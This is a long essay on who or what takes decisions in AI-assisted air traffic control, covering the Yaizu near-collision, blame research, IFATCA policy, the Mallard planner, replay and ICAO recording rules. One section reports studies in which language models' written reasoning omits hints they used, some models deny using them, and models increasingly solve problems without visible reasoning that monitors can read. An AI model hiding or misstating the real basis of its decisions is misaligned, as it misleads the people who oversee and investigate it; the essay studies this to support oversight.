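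Sakurai's argument on foreseeability seems the better one. A controller who knows in general how the system works may still not know, with an alert flashing and twenty seconds gone, which way it is about to send each aircraft. The majority's strongest argument is that giving the instruction to the right flight was entirely within the trainee's control, and that the readback gave both controllers a chance to catch the error.

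### Four reasons for clarity

Yaizu had a clear record of who spoke, and still took almost ten years to settle. If part of the instruction had come from software, and nothing showed which part, even the starting point would have been in dispute. The argument for keeping that starting point clear has four premises:

1. The right remedy for a failure depends on its source.
2. People who work alongside a machine have to know what it has already done.
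3. Nobody should answer for what they could not control.
4. The public is owed an account of how others decide about its safety.

Conclusion: a service provider should be able to show who or what took each decision.

Each premise gives some support to the conclusion on its own, so a reader can reject one and still accept the conclusion. But the premises call for different amounts of detail, and some are much easier to defend than others.

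### Remedies depend on the source

If the software caused the event in the invented climb but the provider blames the controller's inattention, it will retrain the controller while the software goes on overestimating the climb of every heavy aircraft at every centre that uses it. If the prediction was sound and the controller accepted it for the wrong flight, redesigning the software would waste money. The cause could also be a procedure that lets proposals reach the controller with only a few seconds left to judge them. Overlooking a software error is more serious than overlooking a human slip, because the software error repeats until somebody corrects it, while the slip usually involves one person on one day.

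Even a provider that plans to improve everything within reach needs to trace the source of an accident, because otherwise it may miss the right measures. Japan's civil aviation bureau came close to improving everything. On 27 June 2001, a year before the final accident report, it drew up measures that covered controllers' aptitude tests and working conditions, one-way routes, clearer flight numbers and a stronger conflict alert. But investigators had published an interim report five days earlier. Nobody would think to make a conflict alert account for turns without first learning that a turn had kept it from working properly.

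Broad programmes also take time, and an unidentified fault stays in service in the meantime. The final report on Yaizu recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, state explicitly that pilots must follow the collision avoidance system. The report came out on 12 July 2002, eleven days after similarly contradictory instructions from a controller and a collision avoidance system ended in a collision over Überlingen, Germany.

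This is the strongest of the four premises, and it requires the most detail. A log entry reading "software proposed, controller accepted" would not show whether the fault was a bad climb estimate or a bad rule for choosing among good estimates.

### Colleagues need to know what the machine has done

At Yaizu, both collision avoidance systems had already issued orders when the controllers next tried to help. The trainee twice told 958 to turn right and got no answer. The supervisor then told "957", a flight that did not exist, to descend, and told 907 to climb. According to SKYbrary, neither crew had reported its order to the ground, although the regulations required it. The controllers therefore did not know what those orders were. Officials afterwards planned to show such orders on controllers' radar screens.

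Whether a colleague is a person or a program also matters before anything goes wrong. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and interviewed them. Controllers leave some agreements about handing over aircraft unspoken and use shortcuts that save time and fuel when they work with an experienced colleague whose style they know. With a newcomer, they spell things out and work more cautiously. A controller who did not know that software was running the next sector could not make this adjustment, and might leave unspoken something the software could not infer.

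The objection is that more information can make the work harder. In an earlier report on British controllers in *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) quote one who said that a prediction tool could overload its user, and that at least half of the conflicts it pointed out were never conflicts. A notice for every machine action would also take away the relief that delegating work to machines is meant to bring.

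Controllers can know what a machine has done without receiving a message about each step, if each aircraft's label shows who or what is controlling it and they can look up its latest clearance. This isn't always enough. In de Rooij's experiment, colour labels marked the flights the software controlled, but one controller still missed a conflict with one of them. A display also has to alert controllers when the machine's action affects their own traffic, and predicting when that will happen can go wrong.

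### Nobody should answer for what they could not control

Machines complicate this old principle in two opposite ways. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described one of them in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know what it will do and can influence it. With an ordinary machine, somebody can, because the manufacturer specifies how it behaves and the operator agrees to use it as the manual describes. One or the other is at fault when something goes wrong. But a machine that learns from experience can change the rules it follows after it leaves the factory. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict the new rules, neither has enough control to be fairly held responsible. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so the responsibility gap would remain.

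The gap looks narrower in air traffic control than in his examples, because Maastricht's ARGOS follows rules that people wrote, and a provider can freeze a trained model and test it before using it. But Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that gaps can also arise with systems that do not learn, because the causes can be organisational and legal as well as technical. If a supplier writes the software, a provider sets its margins and a regulator approves the result, each may do its part acceptably and the system may still issue a bad clearance.

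The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the system, even if that person had little control over what it did. Her cases include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew lost control. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish pointed out that automation had also contributed by reducing their practice at manual flying and then handing them the aircraft at a difficult moment.

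The crumple zone seems the more pressing of the two dangers here, because the law and the providers' own rules already name a human for every flight. Yaizu is partly an example, since the controllers had little chance of learning what the collision avoidance systems had ordered, but the trainee did choose the words of the instruction. The invented example of the climb fits better, because the controller relied on a prediction that nothing on the screen contradicted.

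Making one person answer for everything could remove the need to establish who or what acted, but this suits a ship's captain better than a controller. A captain traditionally answers for whatever happens on board, even while asleep, which makes captains careful about whom they leave on watch and avoids arguments about whose fault something was. This works because captains have wide powers over the crew and its work. A controller usually does not choose the software or set its margins, and may have no say in whether to use it. Strict answerability would suit the service provider better, since it controls these things, and would give it a reason to keep good records.

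### How people divide blame

Several experiments have tested whether ordinary people's judgements follow the crumple-zone pattern. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge of the car and another could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers worried that juries would therefore react too weakly to faulty automation.

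An accepted proposal that goes wrong is often a case of this kind, because the software's estimate was bad and the controller failed to catch it. The result suggests that lay judges would lean towards blaming the controller. A record showing how little the controller could have seen might correct for this, but the study did not test that.

The bias seems to reverse when the machine acts alone. *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in the same situations. People took the difficulty of the situation into account, but consistently blamed the automated cars more. If both findings carry over to air traffic control, whether an event counts as shared control or as a machine acting alone could change who takes the blame, even with identical clearances. Parties to a court case would then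 have reason to dispute whether an event belongs in the earlier table's row for software controlling a delegated flight.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked similar questions about bail decisions in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*. Participants blamed people and AI systems to a similar degree, and saw them as causes of a decision to a similar degree. They gave people more forward-looking duties, such as making sure that things go well in future, but expected both people and AI systems to justify their decisions. Participants therefore did not treat "responsible" as a single quantity, which gives some support for keeping the four notions separate.

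All of these studies used members of the public who read short descriptions, and none involved controllers or investigators. A professional with the radar replay would presumably be harder to sway. Jurors, politicians and newspaper readers are more like the participants.

### IFATCA on AI and liability

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) considered the third premise at its 2025 conference in Abu Dhabi. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) (an ATCO is an air traffic control officer) sets out the federation's existing policy. Under this policy, AI should only support decisions and must not replace the controller's decisions. A controller's responsibility should be proportionate to the level of automation and to the controller's ability to intervene. Controllers should not be held responsible for a loss of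 separation that results from an automated system's advice on resolving a conflict, or for inaccurate data that they had no way to check.

The paper proposed a further clause requiring that controllers using AI know their roles and duties, and that "decision-making accountability" be clearly laid out. It also argued that controllers should be free to refuse an AI tool until liability is settled. IFATCA's policy does not bind courts, and the paper conceded that each state's legal system ultimately decides who is liable.

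In its paper, IFATCA is least confident about a controller who rejects the software's advice. If the controller believes a proposed turn is wrong and does something else, and the aircraft lose separation anyway, IFATCA expects that in practice the controller would almost certainly be liable. A study of medical liability gives this some support. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had advised standard care, doctors who accepted the advice ran less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. A controller who expected the same treatment would have a reason to accept doubtful proposals, which would turn still more approvals into formalities.

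The proportional rule is attractive but hard to apply. In de Rooij's simulations the software controlled the flights most of the time, which suggests a large reduction in the controllers' responsibility, but the controllers could take back any flight whenever they liked, which suggests no reduction. To choose between these readings, an investigator would have to know who controlled the flight in question and what the controller could see. Applying IFATCA's own policy therefore requires the kind of record that some controllers might fear.

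### The public is owed an account

Passengers cannot choose who controls their flight or inspect the equipment, and most airspace has only one provider. They bear the risk of decisions they have no part in, so someone owes them an explanation when those decisions go wrong. The 24 House Democrats who asked the FAA how it measures the use of SMART's recommendations were asking for this kind of explanation. The agency can answer only if someone has recorded which recommendations people accepted.

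On an ordinary day, many passengers want to arrive safely and have little interest in whether a person or a program proposed the descent. After an accident, an organisation can apologise, pay and promise improvements without opening its logs, but the promise means little unless it concerns what went wrong. The organisation may also be one of the causes. The Yaizu report came from a separate commission, which criticised the state's own alert software and published rules as well as the controllers.

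The public's claim does not extend to names. The commission's full account of Yaizu refers to people by role, such as "the ATC trainee" and "the ATC watch supervisor", and readers lose nothing by it. This premise supports publishing what kind of actor made each decision and why. Under the remedies premise, investigators need considerably more information than that.

### One joint system

A deeper objection is that the question "human or machine?" is badly put. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), a guidance manual, rejects sorting accidents into human and technical failures. People build and use technology, so "It's all human failure, it's just a matter of apportioning responsibility between humans." The manual recommends assessing how well controllers, designers and equipment perform together, and advises against using scales of automation. On this view, the operator,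 supervisor, designer, manager and politician jointly deliver the result, so it makes no sense to single one out as mainly responsible.

Procter and Rouncefield found that British controllers learn where each tool tends to go wrong, partly from colleagues, and check one tool against another when in doubt. Controllers are trained never to rely on tools alone. A clearance that looks like one person's decision therefore draws on a computer's prediction, a colleague's warning about that prediction and years of seeing when it fails. Procter and Rouncefield write about trust and do not argue against dividing credit, but their findings suggest that any clean division would be artificial.

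The objection is right that the decision can't be divided into shares. In the invented climb, the clearance depended on both the software's proposal and the controller's click, so it would be meaningless to call the event 60% software and 40% controller. Producing such percentages is not a good reason to keep a decision record.

A record can show who proposed and who approved an action without assigning shares. Someone studying the joint system needs to see how its parts acted on each other, including what the software displayed, when it displayed it and what the controller did next. A record that reduced this to "the sector cleared the flight" would hide the interaction that IFATCA wants people to study. The manual's sentence about apportioning responsibility between humans also supports recording who acted, because apportioning it between the designer and the controller requires knowing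 which of them the error came through.

Joint responsibility does not protect controllers from conviction. The Supreme Court of Japan accepted that it would be wrong to lay all responsibility for the Yaizu near-collision on the two controllers, since the rules on conflicting orders were unclear and the captain lacked information about his aircraft's performance. It held that this did not affect their guilt, and they were the only people sentenced.

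### Whether a clear label invites blame

Controllers also worry that prosecutors can use a record that clearly identifies who approved a clearance to decide whom to charge. At Yaizu nobody could dispute which controller had spoken the wrong flight number, and convictions followed. Organisations of front-line aviation staff and the Flight Safety Foundation criticised the outcome as contrary to just culture, the policy that honest mistakes should go unpunished, according to ATC Network's *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction*. FlightGlobal reported that IFATCA also condemned the outcome and argued that such prosecutions make it harder for investigators to obtain cooperation.

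Judge Sakurai called the risk that people will hide mistakes for fear of prosecution an important question for the future. Her colleague Koji Miyakawa thought that sparing such mistakes from prosecution for the sake of better investigations would go against the public's common sense. Neither cited evidence on how controllers behave after a prosecution, though that behavior matters a great deal to the argument.

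Removing the label would not protect controllers, because radio recordings would still identify whoever spoke. When a controller has read out an unsafe software proposal, a record of the proposal is the controller's best evidence. The same record could show that the controller accepted it within a second without looking at anything else. Clarity therefore helps controllers who check proposals carefully and may hurt those who accept them without checking, at least where a court can obtain the record.

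## What it means to know the basis of a decision

Whether a controller accepted a proposal carefully or carelessly depends on the basis of the decision. The basis is the information, rules and reasoning that a person or program actually used to make the decision. A justification is the case someone makes for it afterwards. The two often match, since a controller who turned a flight to avoid a storm will usually say so. But suppose a controller forgets a third aircraft and clears a climb across its path, and the third aircraft happens to turn away. The next day, after watching the radar replay, the controller may sincerely explain that the third aircraft was turning and so posed no threat. That is a good justification, but it was not part of the basis, because the controller had forgotten the aircraft when clearing the climb.

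Anyone trying to prevent an accident needs to know the basis of the decision, because the justification would not reveal the lapse of memory. If the lapse happens again, the third aircraft may fly straight on.

### Four parts of a basis

In the invented climb, the software's proposal and the controller's acceptance were separate decisions, and each had a basis with four parts.

| | Software proposing the climb | Controller accepting it |
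|---|---|---|
| Available | The airline's figure for the aircraft's real weight, on request | The pilot, who could have said how fast the aircraft would climb |
| Fed in or shown | Aircraft type, level, speed, forecast wind and a standard weight | The proposal, both predicted paths, and a flight strip giving a distant destination |
| Used | Mostly the type and the standard weight | Perhaps only the gap between the two paths |
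| Rule or model | A climb model, and a rule that a climb is acceptable if it ends before the paths cross | A habit of accepting gaps of that size |

The remedy depends on which part failed. If the software never received the aircraft's real weight, the provider could arrange for airlines to send it. If the controller overlooked the distant destination on the strip, training might help, because a distant destination suggests a heavy load of fuel. If the controller considered the destination and still thought the gap was wide enough, their habit of accepting such gaps needs to change.

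Storing what information was available and what was shown is mostly a technical job, but it is much harder to find out what information the controller or the software used and how it led to the choice.

### What a controller used

A screen recording shows what a controller could have seen. At Yaizu, the two controllers were responsible for flight 958, and both had forgotten it. Eye tracking might not have shown whether they were aware of it either. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for signs of disease, after inserting a picture of a gorilla into one set. Twenty did not report the gorilla, and 12 of those had looked straight at it.

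Actions are better evidence. A controller who measured the distance between two aircraft just before clearing one of them to climb almost certainly used the result. But most of what controllers take in doesn't lead to a key press, so somebody has to ask them about it. Interviews can reveal the plan the controller had in mind, another aircraft that worried them more, or a private rule of thumb, such as that the tool overestimates how well aircraft climb on hot days.

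The wording of a question can change what a person remembers. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. People asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated 40.5 miles per hour on average, against 34 for people asked about cars that "hit" each other. An investigator who asks why a controller "missed" an aircraft suggests that the controller failed to notice it, which may change how the controller remembers the event.

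People can also remember what they did and still be wrong about why. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none volunteered position as a reason.

Hindsight affects the interviewer as much as the controller. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Once everyone knows that the heavy flight climbed slowly, its distant destination looks like an obvious warning, and the controller may come to believe they noticed it at the time.

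Interviewing the controller before showing them any recording protects what they remember, but a recording can bring back details they would otherwise lose. An investigator can do both in that order and keep the two accounts separate.

### Software that follows written rules

How easily anyone can find the basis of a program's decision depends on how the program works. If it follows written rules, a person with the inputs, the rules and the settings in force can work through the decision by hand. At Yaizu, investigators could trace the late conflict alert to the way the alerting software handled turns. If ARGOS rejected a solution for leaving too small a margin, anyone who knew the required margins could see why.

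This becomes slow when hundreds of rules interact. The basis is still there, but somebody has to find the few rules that mattered.

### How Mallard keeps a trail

Mallard, an experimental British program, is meant to keep track of those rules as it plans. Kent, De Ath and colleagues designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026). Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so Mallard only has to choose among lanes, levels and speeds.

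The smallest unit of Mallard's plan has a trigger, an action and a completion condition. The action is an ordinary clearance, such as a climb to 33,000 feet. Mallard issues it when the trigger occurs, for example when two aircraft are more than 5 nautical miles apart sideways, rather than at a fixed time. It then uses the completion condition to check that the aircraft has done as instructed. A few units make up a manoeuvre, such as moving to the left lane, staying there until the other aircraft has passed, and returning. A chain of units from sector entry to exit makes up a flight plan, and the flight plans together make up the sector plan.

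An investigator could therefore trace any clearance up through the plan. They might find, for example, that it went out because a particular condition was met, and that it was the second step of a manoeuvre Mallard had added to the plan to resolve a predicted conflict.

Every few seconds, Mallard simulates the sector for up to an hour ahead, allowing for changes in wind and for slow pilots. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives further instructions, in case the radio fails. If two aircraft would come too close, Mallard traces the conflict back to the step that was controlling each aircraft at that point, a method Kent and colleagues call causal attribution. In a head-on conflict, the step at fault may be "follow the centre of the route" rather than a descent planned for later, so Mallard replaces the first step and keeps the descent.

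To choose a replacement, Mallard assigns the conflict to one of 36 classes based on the aircraft's vertical movements, headings and relative speeds. Each class has a ranked list of strategies. The general list starts with moving both aircraft into side lanes, followed by descending, climbing, exchanging levels, and matching speeds so that one aircraft trails the other. Mallard inserts a strategy into the plans and simulates the whole sector again. If this creates a new conflict, it tries to resolve that one too, applying up to three strategies in a row. If that fails, it undoes the last change and tries the next strategy. It accepts the first complete plan that passes. If none does, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller, which the researchers count as a failure.

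Mallard keeps a history of the strategies it selected, and a prototype display lets a controller step through it. If Mallard had sent a flight down when a lane change looked easier, the history should show what went wrong with the lane change. It would not always show why Mallard didn't choose a climb, because Mallard stops at the first safe plan and may never have tried one. An earlier decision can also restrict a later one. Once Mallard has moved an aircraft to the right, it will not move it back to the left until the danger has passed, so investigators may have to look further back to see why it skipped an obvious option. The history also does not explain the order in which Mallard tries strategies, such as a descent before a climb, which experts helped set beforehand.

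Mallard also depends on its simulator. If the simulator overestimated how fast heavy aircraft climb, Mallard would leave a clear and accurate record of how it reached a bad clearance. The evidence is preliminary. Controllers who walked through examples found the logic broadly familiar, and the researchers have run Mallard on a small subset of the exercises in the adapted NATS course.

### Neural networks and explanations added afterwards

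A neural network keeps no such trail. It computes outputs from inputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted, and usually no single weight corresponds to a rule. The prediction in the invented climb could come from such a network. Anyone with the inputs and the weights can repeat the arithmetic, so in one sense the basis is completely known, but the arithmetic doesn't provide an explanation short enough to understand, such as "it assumed the aircraft was light".

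EASA distinguishes between explaining a model as a whole and explaining one of its outputs after the fact. A saliency map explains an output by marking the inputs to which it is most sensitive. For the climb, it might highlight the aircraft type and show that the wind hardly mattered. Another method fits a simple formula that behaves like the network in similar cases. EASA lists both methods but says its examples apply mainly to image recognition.

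Both methods are approximations added afterwards, and they can misrepresent the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have depended on what the networks had learned. Under EASA's objective EXP-17, developers should ensure that explanations given to users are valid, but the concept paper suggests no way of doing so. Investigators are safer treating a saliency map as a lead to test. If the map suggests that an aircraft's weight made no difference, they can change that weight and run the network again.

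### Language models and the reasons they write

Language models seem to avoid this problem because they can write out their reasons in plain English, and researchers have begun testing them as controllers. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer a real pilot's radio calls from a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. Across 540 runs of 36 exchanges each, the models reliably sounded like controllers but did less well on the content of the instructions. The study did not include any of the strongest models of late 2026.

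A model that had begun acknowledging every call answered "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and given the pilot the next frequency. When researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's words, it handled the same call correctly. The basis of its answer therefore included its own earlier mistakes, and nobody could have discovered this by reading only that call and reply.

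These models produced only the radio messages. Many systems also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A record could store that text as the basis of a decision, but the text may omit factors that influenced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the factors that caused the output. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the hint changes the answer and whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), early tests of this kind found that features the reasoning never mentioned systematically influenced the answers.

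*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models' written reasoning disclosed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's tests of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Some models' output has denied that a question contained a hint when they had demonstrably used one. In air traffic control, a supplier's instruction to favour cheaper routes might act as such a hint and shape a clearance whose written reasons mention only the weather.

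*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. But models can also keep writing steps long after settling on an answer. The faithfulness of written reasoning therefore depends heavily on how much a model can do without writing anything down, and that is changing quickly.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT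 Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Choosing a clearance usually takes a controller much less time than that. None of these tests involved air traffic, and judging converging aircraft may be harder for a language model than the controller's time suggests. But if the comparison holds, a model could choose a clearance without writing anything, and the reasons it states might justify the choice without being the basis for it. This problem will probably get worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) count working out what happened in an incident as part of overseeing AI. They found that many of the properties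 that make such oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

The written reasoning is still worth keeping because it sometimes reveals the basis of the decision, and a mismatch between the reasons and the clearance would be worth investigating. It is about as trustworthy as the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings. But a program, unlike the shoppers, can be rerun on the same choice from exactly the same state.

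### Replay

Replay means running the same software version on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same output. It is the strongest test of the recorded basis for a machine's decision, because a match shows that those inputs and the software are enough to produce the decision. The output compared should be detailed, because the software could match a choice between "climb" and "stay level" by luck but is very unlikely to reproduce a full list of options and predicted paths that way.

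Investigators can also experiment with a replay, for example by entering the aircraft's real weight in place of the standard one to see whether the proposal to climb disappears. If they change the wind and the proposal stays the same, the wind made no difference in this case, even though the software received it. Nobody can do this reliably with a person. The nearest equivalent is the MUFASA experiment, in which controllers sometimes rejected their own disguised solutions.

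Missing inputs are the simplest obstacle to knowing the basis of a decision. If the software used a radar update, a weather file and a message from the neighbouring centre, investigators need all of them as the software received them. A radar track cleaned up afterwards may not be good enough. For a language model, the inputs include its instructions and the whole conversation so far. Ghazanfari and colleagues stored both for every run.

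Replay can also fail because the model has changed. If a provider retrains its climb model every month, reproducing a proposal made in June requires an archived copy of the June model. Three of the models in the San Francisco experiment ran on their suppliers' computers. An air traffic system built that way could be replayed only while the supplier kept the old version running.

Language models often choose each word at random from the likely candidates, so a single replay is inconclusive. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran every condition three times because the answers varied. Investigators would have to run such a system many times to estimate how often it gives the original clearance, unless it had stored the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of choices.

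Rule-based programs can involve chance too. Mallard, for example, tests its plans against randomly varied conditions. If a plan would fail in 2% of plausible conditions and a program tests it in 50 of them, the plan has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of passing every test. The program could approve that plan on the day and reject it in nearly two out of three replays.

Timing can make a replay differ from the original in subtler ways. If a position report reaches the software half a second late, it may miss one planning cycle and enter the next. A replay that uses the time the radar measured the position, rather than the time the report arrived, may then produce a different plan. A program that searches until its time runs out may also find a better answer on a faster computer. Mallard, at least in its published design, avoids this problem by limiting the number of successive changes rather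 than the search time.

Even a perfect replay shows only that an output follows from the inputs, not that the decision was sound. The software would propose the same climb because it would start from the same standard weight, and the Yaizu conflict alert would come just as late. To find out whether the inputs were true, investigators have to compare them with other evidence, such as the airline's own figure for the weight. To judge the rule, they need data from many flights, because a sensible rule sometimes leads to a bad outcome and a reckless one usually does not.

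### Explanations for seconds and for months

The controller had perhaps ten seconds to accept or refuse the climb, while an investigator can spend weeks on replays. EASA therefore divides explainability, the ability to tell people how a system produced its results, by who needs it. Operational explainability is for people using the system at work, such as controllers and their supervisors. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want much more detail about the system's inner workings. EASA expects investigators to need explanations at every level of automation, including Level 3B, where the system has no user to receive them.

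Objective EXP-12 says that an explanation should let the person receiving it assess whether a decision was appropriate, and lists six things it might contain. EASA wrote the list for users, but it suits investigators too. For the invented climb, the two versions might look like this:

| What the explanation covers | For the controller, in seconds | For the investigator, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Earlier climb, saves fuel" | The aims the provider set for the tool |
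| Assumptions and context of training | Learned beforehand: predictions are weaker for very heavy flights | Which flights were in the training data, and how many were this heavy |
| Usual way of reasoning | Learned beforehand: how the tool predicts a climb | The full calculation, with the effect of each input tested by replay |
| Context taken into account | The crossing flight, highlighted on the screen | Every aircraft and weather value the software received or discarded |
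| Trade-offs | A note if the climb reduces the safety margin | How the software balanced fuel against separation |
| Sources of data | "Weight assumed" | The origin and time of every value |

The shortest entry may be the most useful to the controller. A controller can read "Weight assumed" in a moment, and a careful one would then ask the pilot how fast the aircraft could climb. EASA's guidance says that explanations should be concise when time is short and may come afterwards when there is no time, and that users should be able to ask for more detail. It also counts what users learned in training as "latent explainability."

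Kent and colleagues divide Mallard's displays in a similar way. During live control, the controller would see the planned paths, the points where clearances will go out, and any alerts with suggested solutions. The full strategy history would be mainly for training and later review, though a controller could call it up. They have not yet tested either display with controllers.

EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations. That is probably true, but it is a poor reason to give them less detail, because the users who trust a system most are also the most likely to stop checking it.

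An explanation on the screen also becomes part of the controller's basis for a decision, even if it is wrong about why the software made the proposal. If the display had attributed the quick climb to a strong headwind, the controller might have checked the wind, found it as forecast and accepted the proposal. An investigator would then need to know exactly what the display showed, as well as what the software had calculated.

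## What must be recorded today and under the coming rules

Aviation rules already require service providers to keep many records, mostly of what people said and where aircraft went. They require much less evidence of what a controller's screen showed or where the idea for a clearance came from. European regulators and standards bodies are now writing logging rules for AI that would cover part of what is missing.

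### What control centres keep now

Most recording duties start with ICAO. States must follow its standards or declare any differences, while its recommended practices are only advice. National authorities write the standards into their own rules. For example, the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Air Traffic Services* (2026) turns Annex 11, ICAO's rules on air traffic services, into requirements for Fijian providers. It includes an amendment that applied from 26 November 2026.

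IFATCA's *Use of Recorded Data* (2026), a paper for the federation's conference in Bucharest, collects the minimum periods for which ICAO wants recordings kept.

| Recording | What it preserves | ICAO minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and telephone | What controllers and pilots say on those channels | 30 days |
| Data link messages | Clearances sent as text, and the crews' replies | 30 days |
| Surveillance data | Each aircraft's position, height and identity | 30 days |
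| Flight progress strips | The instructions each flight has received | 30 days |
| Weather information | The reports and forecasts supplied to the unit | 30 days |
| Ambient audio | Talk and other sounds around the controller's desk | The last 24 hours of operation, as a recommendation |
| Screen recordings | The controller's display and what the controller did on it | None listed |

According to *Recordings of ATS Operations*, an overview of current practice, surveillance data are a valid way to reconstruct the traffic but do not always show what the controllers observed. For example, a controller may have set a filter that hid some aircraft. A screen recording shows the display as the controller had it, including the filters, the tools they used and how they reacted to alerts. IFATCA counts display recordings among investigators' standard sources. Its list of ICAO minimums gives no retention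 period for them, so the provider or the national regulator presumably decides how long they are kept.

Recording systems automatically delete old data to free storage unless providers set it aside for an investigation, so somebody has to notice a problem within 30 days. That is easy after a loss of separation, which usually sets off an alert. But if a tool slightly overestimates the climb of heavy aircraft, the error could go unnoticed for much longer, and by then the raw data for the early cases would be gone.

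The United States keeps voice recordings for longer, generally 45 days under FAA Order JO 7210.3, the agency's manual for running its facilities. The order also requires controllers to sign on and off each working position, so a log shows who held the position at any minute. Fiji's requirements for providers also have a part on position logs. When two people share one login, as in the earlier case, such a log can show which of them was in charge, provided they signed over promptly. It does not show who or what came up with a clearance.

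### Ambient audio

ICAO recommended ambient recording in 2006. European Union rules (ATS.OR.460) require it unless the national authority decides otherwise. According to IFATCA, few units elsewhere have it. Its purpose is to capture the changes of altitude or route that controllers who sit close together often agree on aloud. Radio and telephone recordings miss these agreements, so an investigator may see an aircraft climb into the next sector and find no record of anyone arranging it.

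ICAO's *Safety Recommendation* (2022) contains a June 2022 proposal by the Netherlands to raise the minimum retention period for ambient recordings from 24 hours of operation to 30 days, both in Annex 11 and in the EU rule. The present minimum is suited to accidents that everyone notices at once. If a pilot reports a close call two days later, or an analyst finds it in the radar data the following week, a centre that never closes may already have deleted the conversation. A small unit open eight hours a day would still have the last three days, because the rule counts hours of operation.

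The minimum was still 24 hours in April 2026, when IFATCA questioned in a paper whether a longer period would serve safety or merely suit investigators who take time to respond. IFATCA inferred that ICAO had weighed storage, equipment and safety when it chose 24 hours and thought a day enough, but conceded that no document confirms this. The distinction between safety and convenience is weaker than it looks, since a recording that disappears before investigators arrive does nothing for safety. Storage is no longer much of an obstacle, since uncompressed audio of telephone quality takes up 8,000 bytes a second, or about 0.7 gigabytes a day and 21 gigabytes for 30 days at one desk. The remaining obstacle is privacy, the controllers' main objection to ambient recording.

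### One climb with three possible origins

Suppose a controller sends a flight a data link clearance to climb to 35,000 feet. The controller may have thought of it unaided, or accepted a proposal from a planning tool, or agreed to a request that a colleague made across the desk. The recordings would look like this:

| Recording | Controller's own idea | Tool's proposal | Colleague's request |
|---|---|---|---|
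| Surveillance data | The aircraft climbs | The aircraft climbs | The aircraft climbs |
| Data link messages | The clearance and the crew's reply | The clearance and the crew's reply | The clearance and the crew's reply |
| Flight progress strip | The new level | The new level | The new level |
| Ambient audio | Nothing | Nothing | The request |
| Screen recording | The controller enters the level | The proposal appears and the controller accepts it | The controller enters the level |

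The three recordings with a 30-day minimum are the same in every column. Only a screen recording would show the tool's part in a decision, and only ambient audio the colleague's. The tool's maker may well keep its own log of proposals, but no ICAO minimum requires the provider to preserve it.

A proposal that the controller rejects leaves even less evidence. If the tool suggested stopping a climb early and the controller dismissed the suggestion, the messages would contain no resulting clearance and the radar would show no change. If a loss of separation followed shortly afterward, an investigator might never learn that the tool had suggested a way to prevent it.

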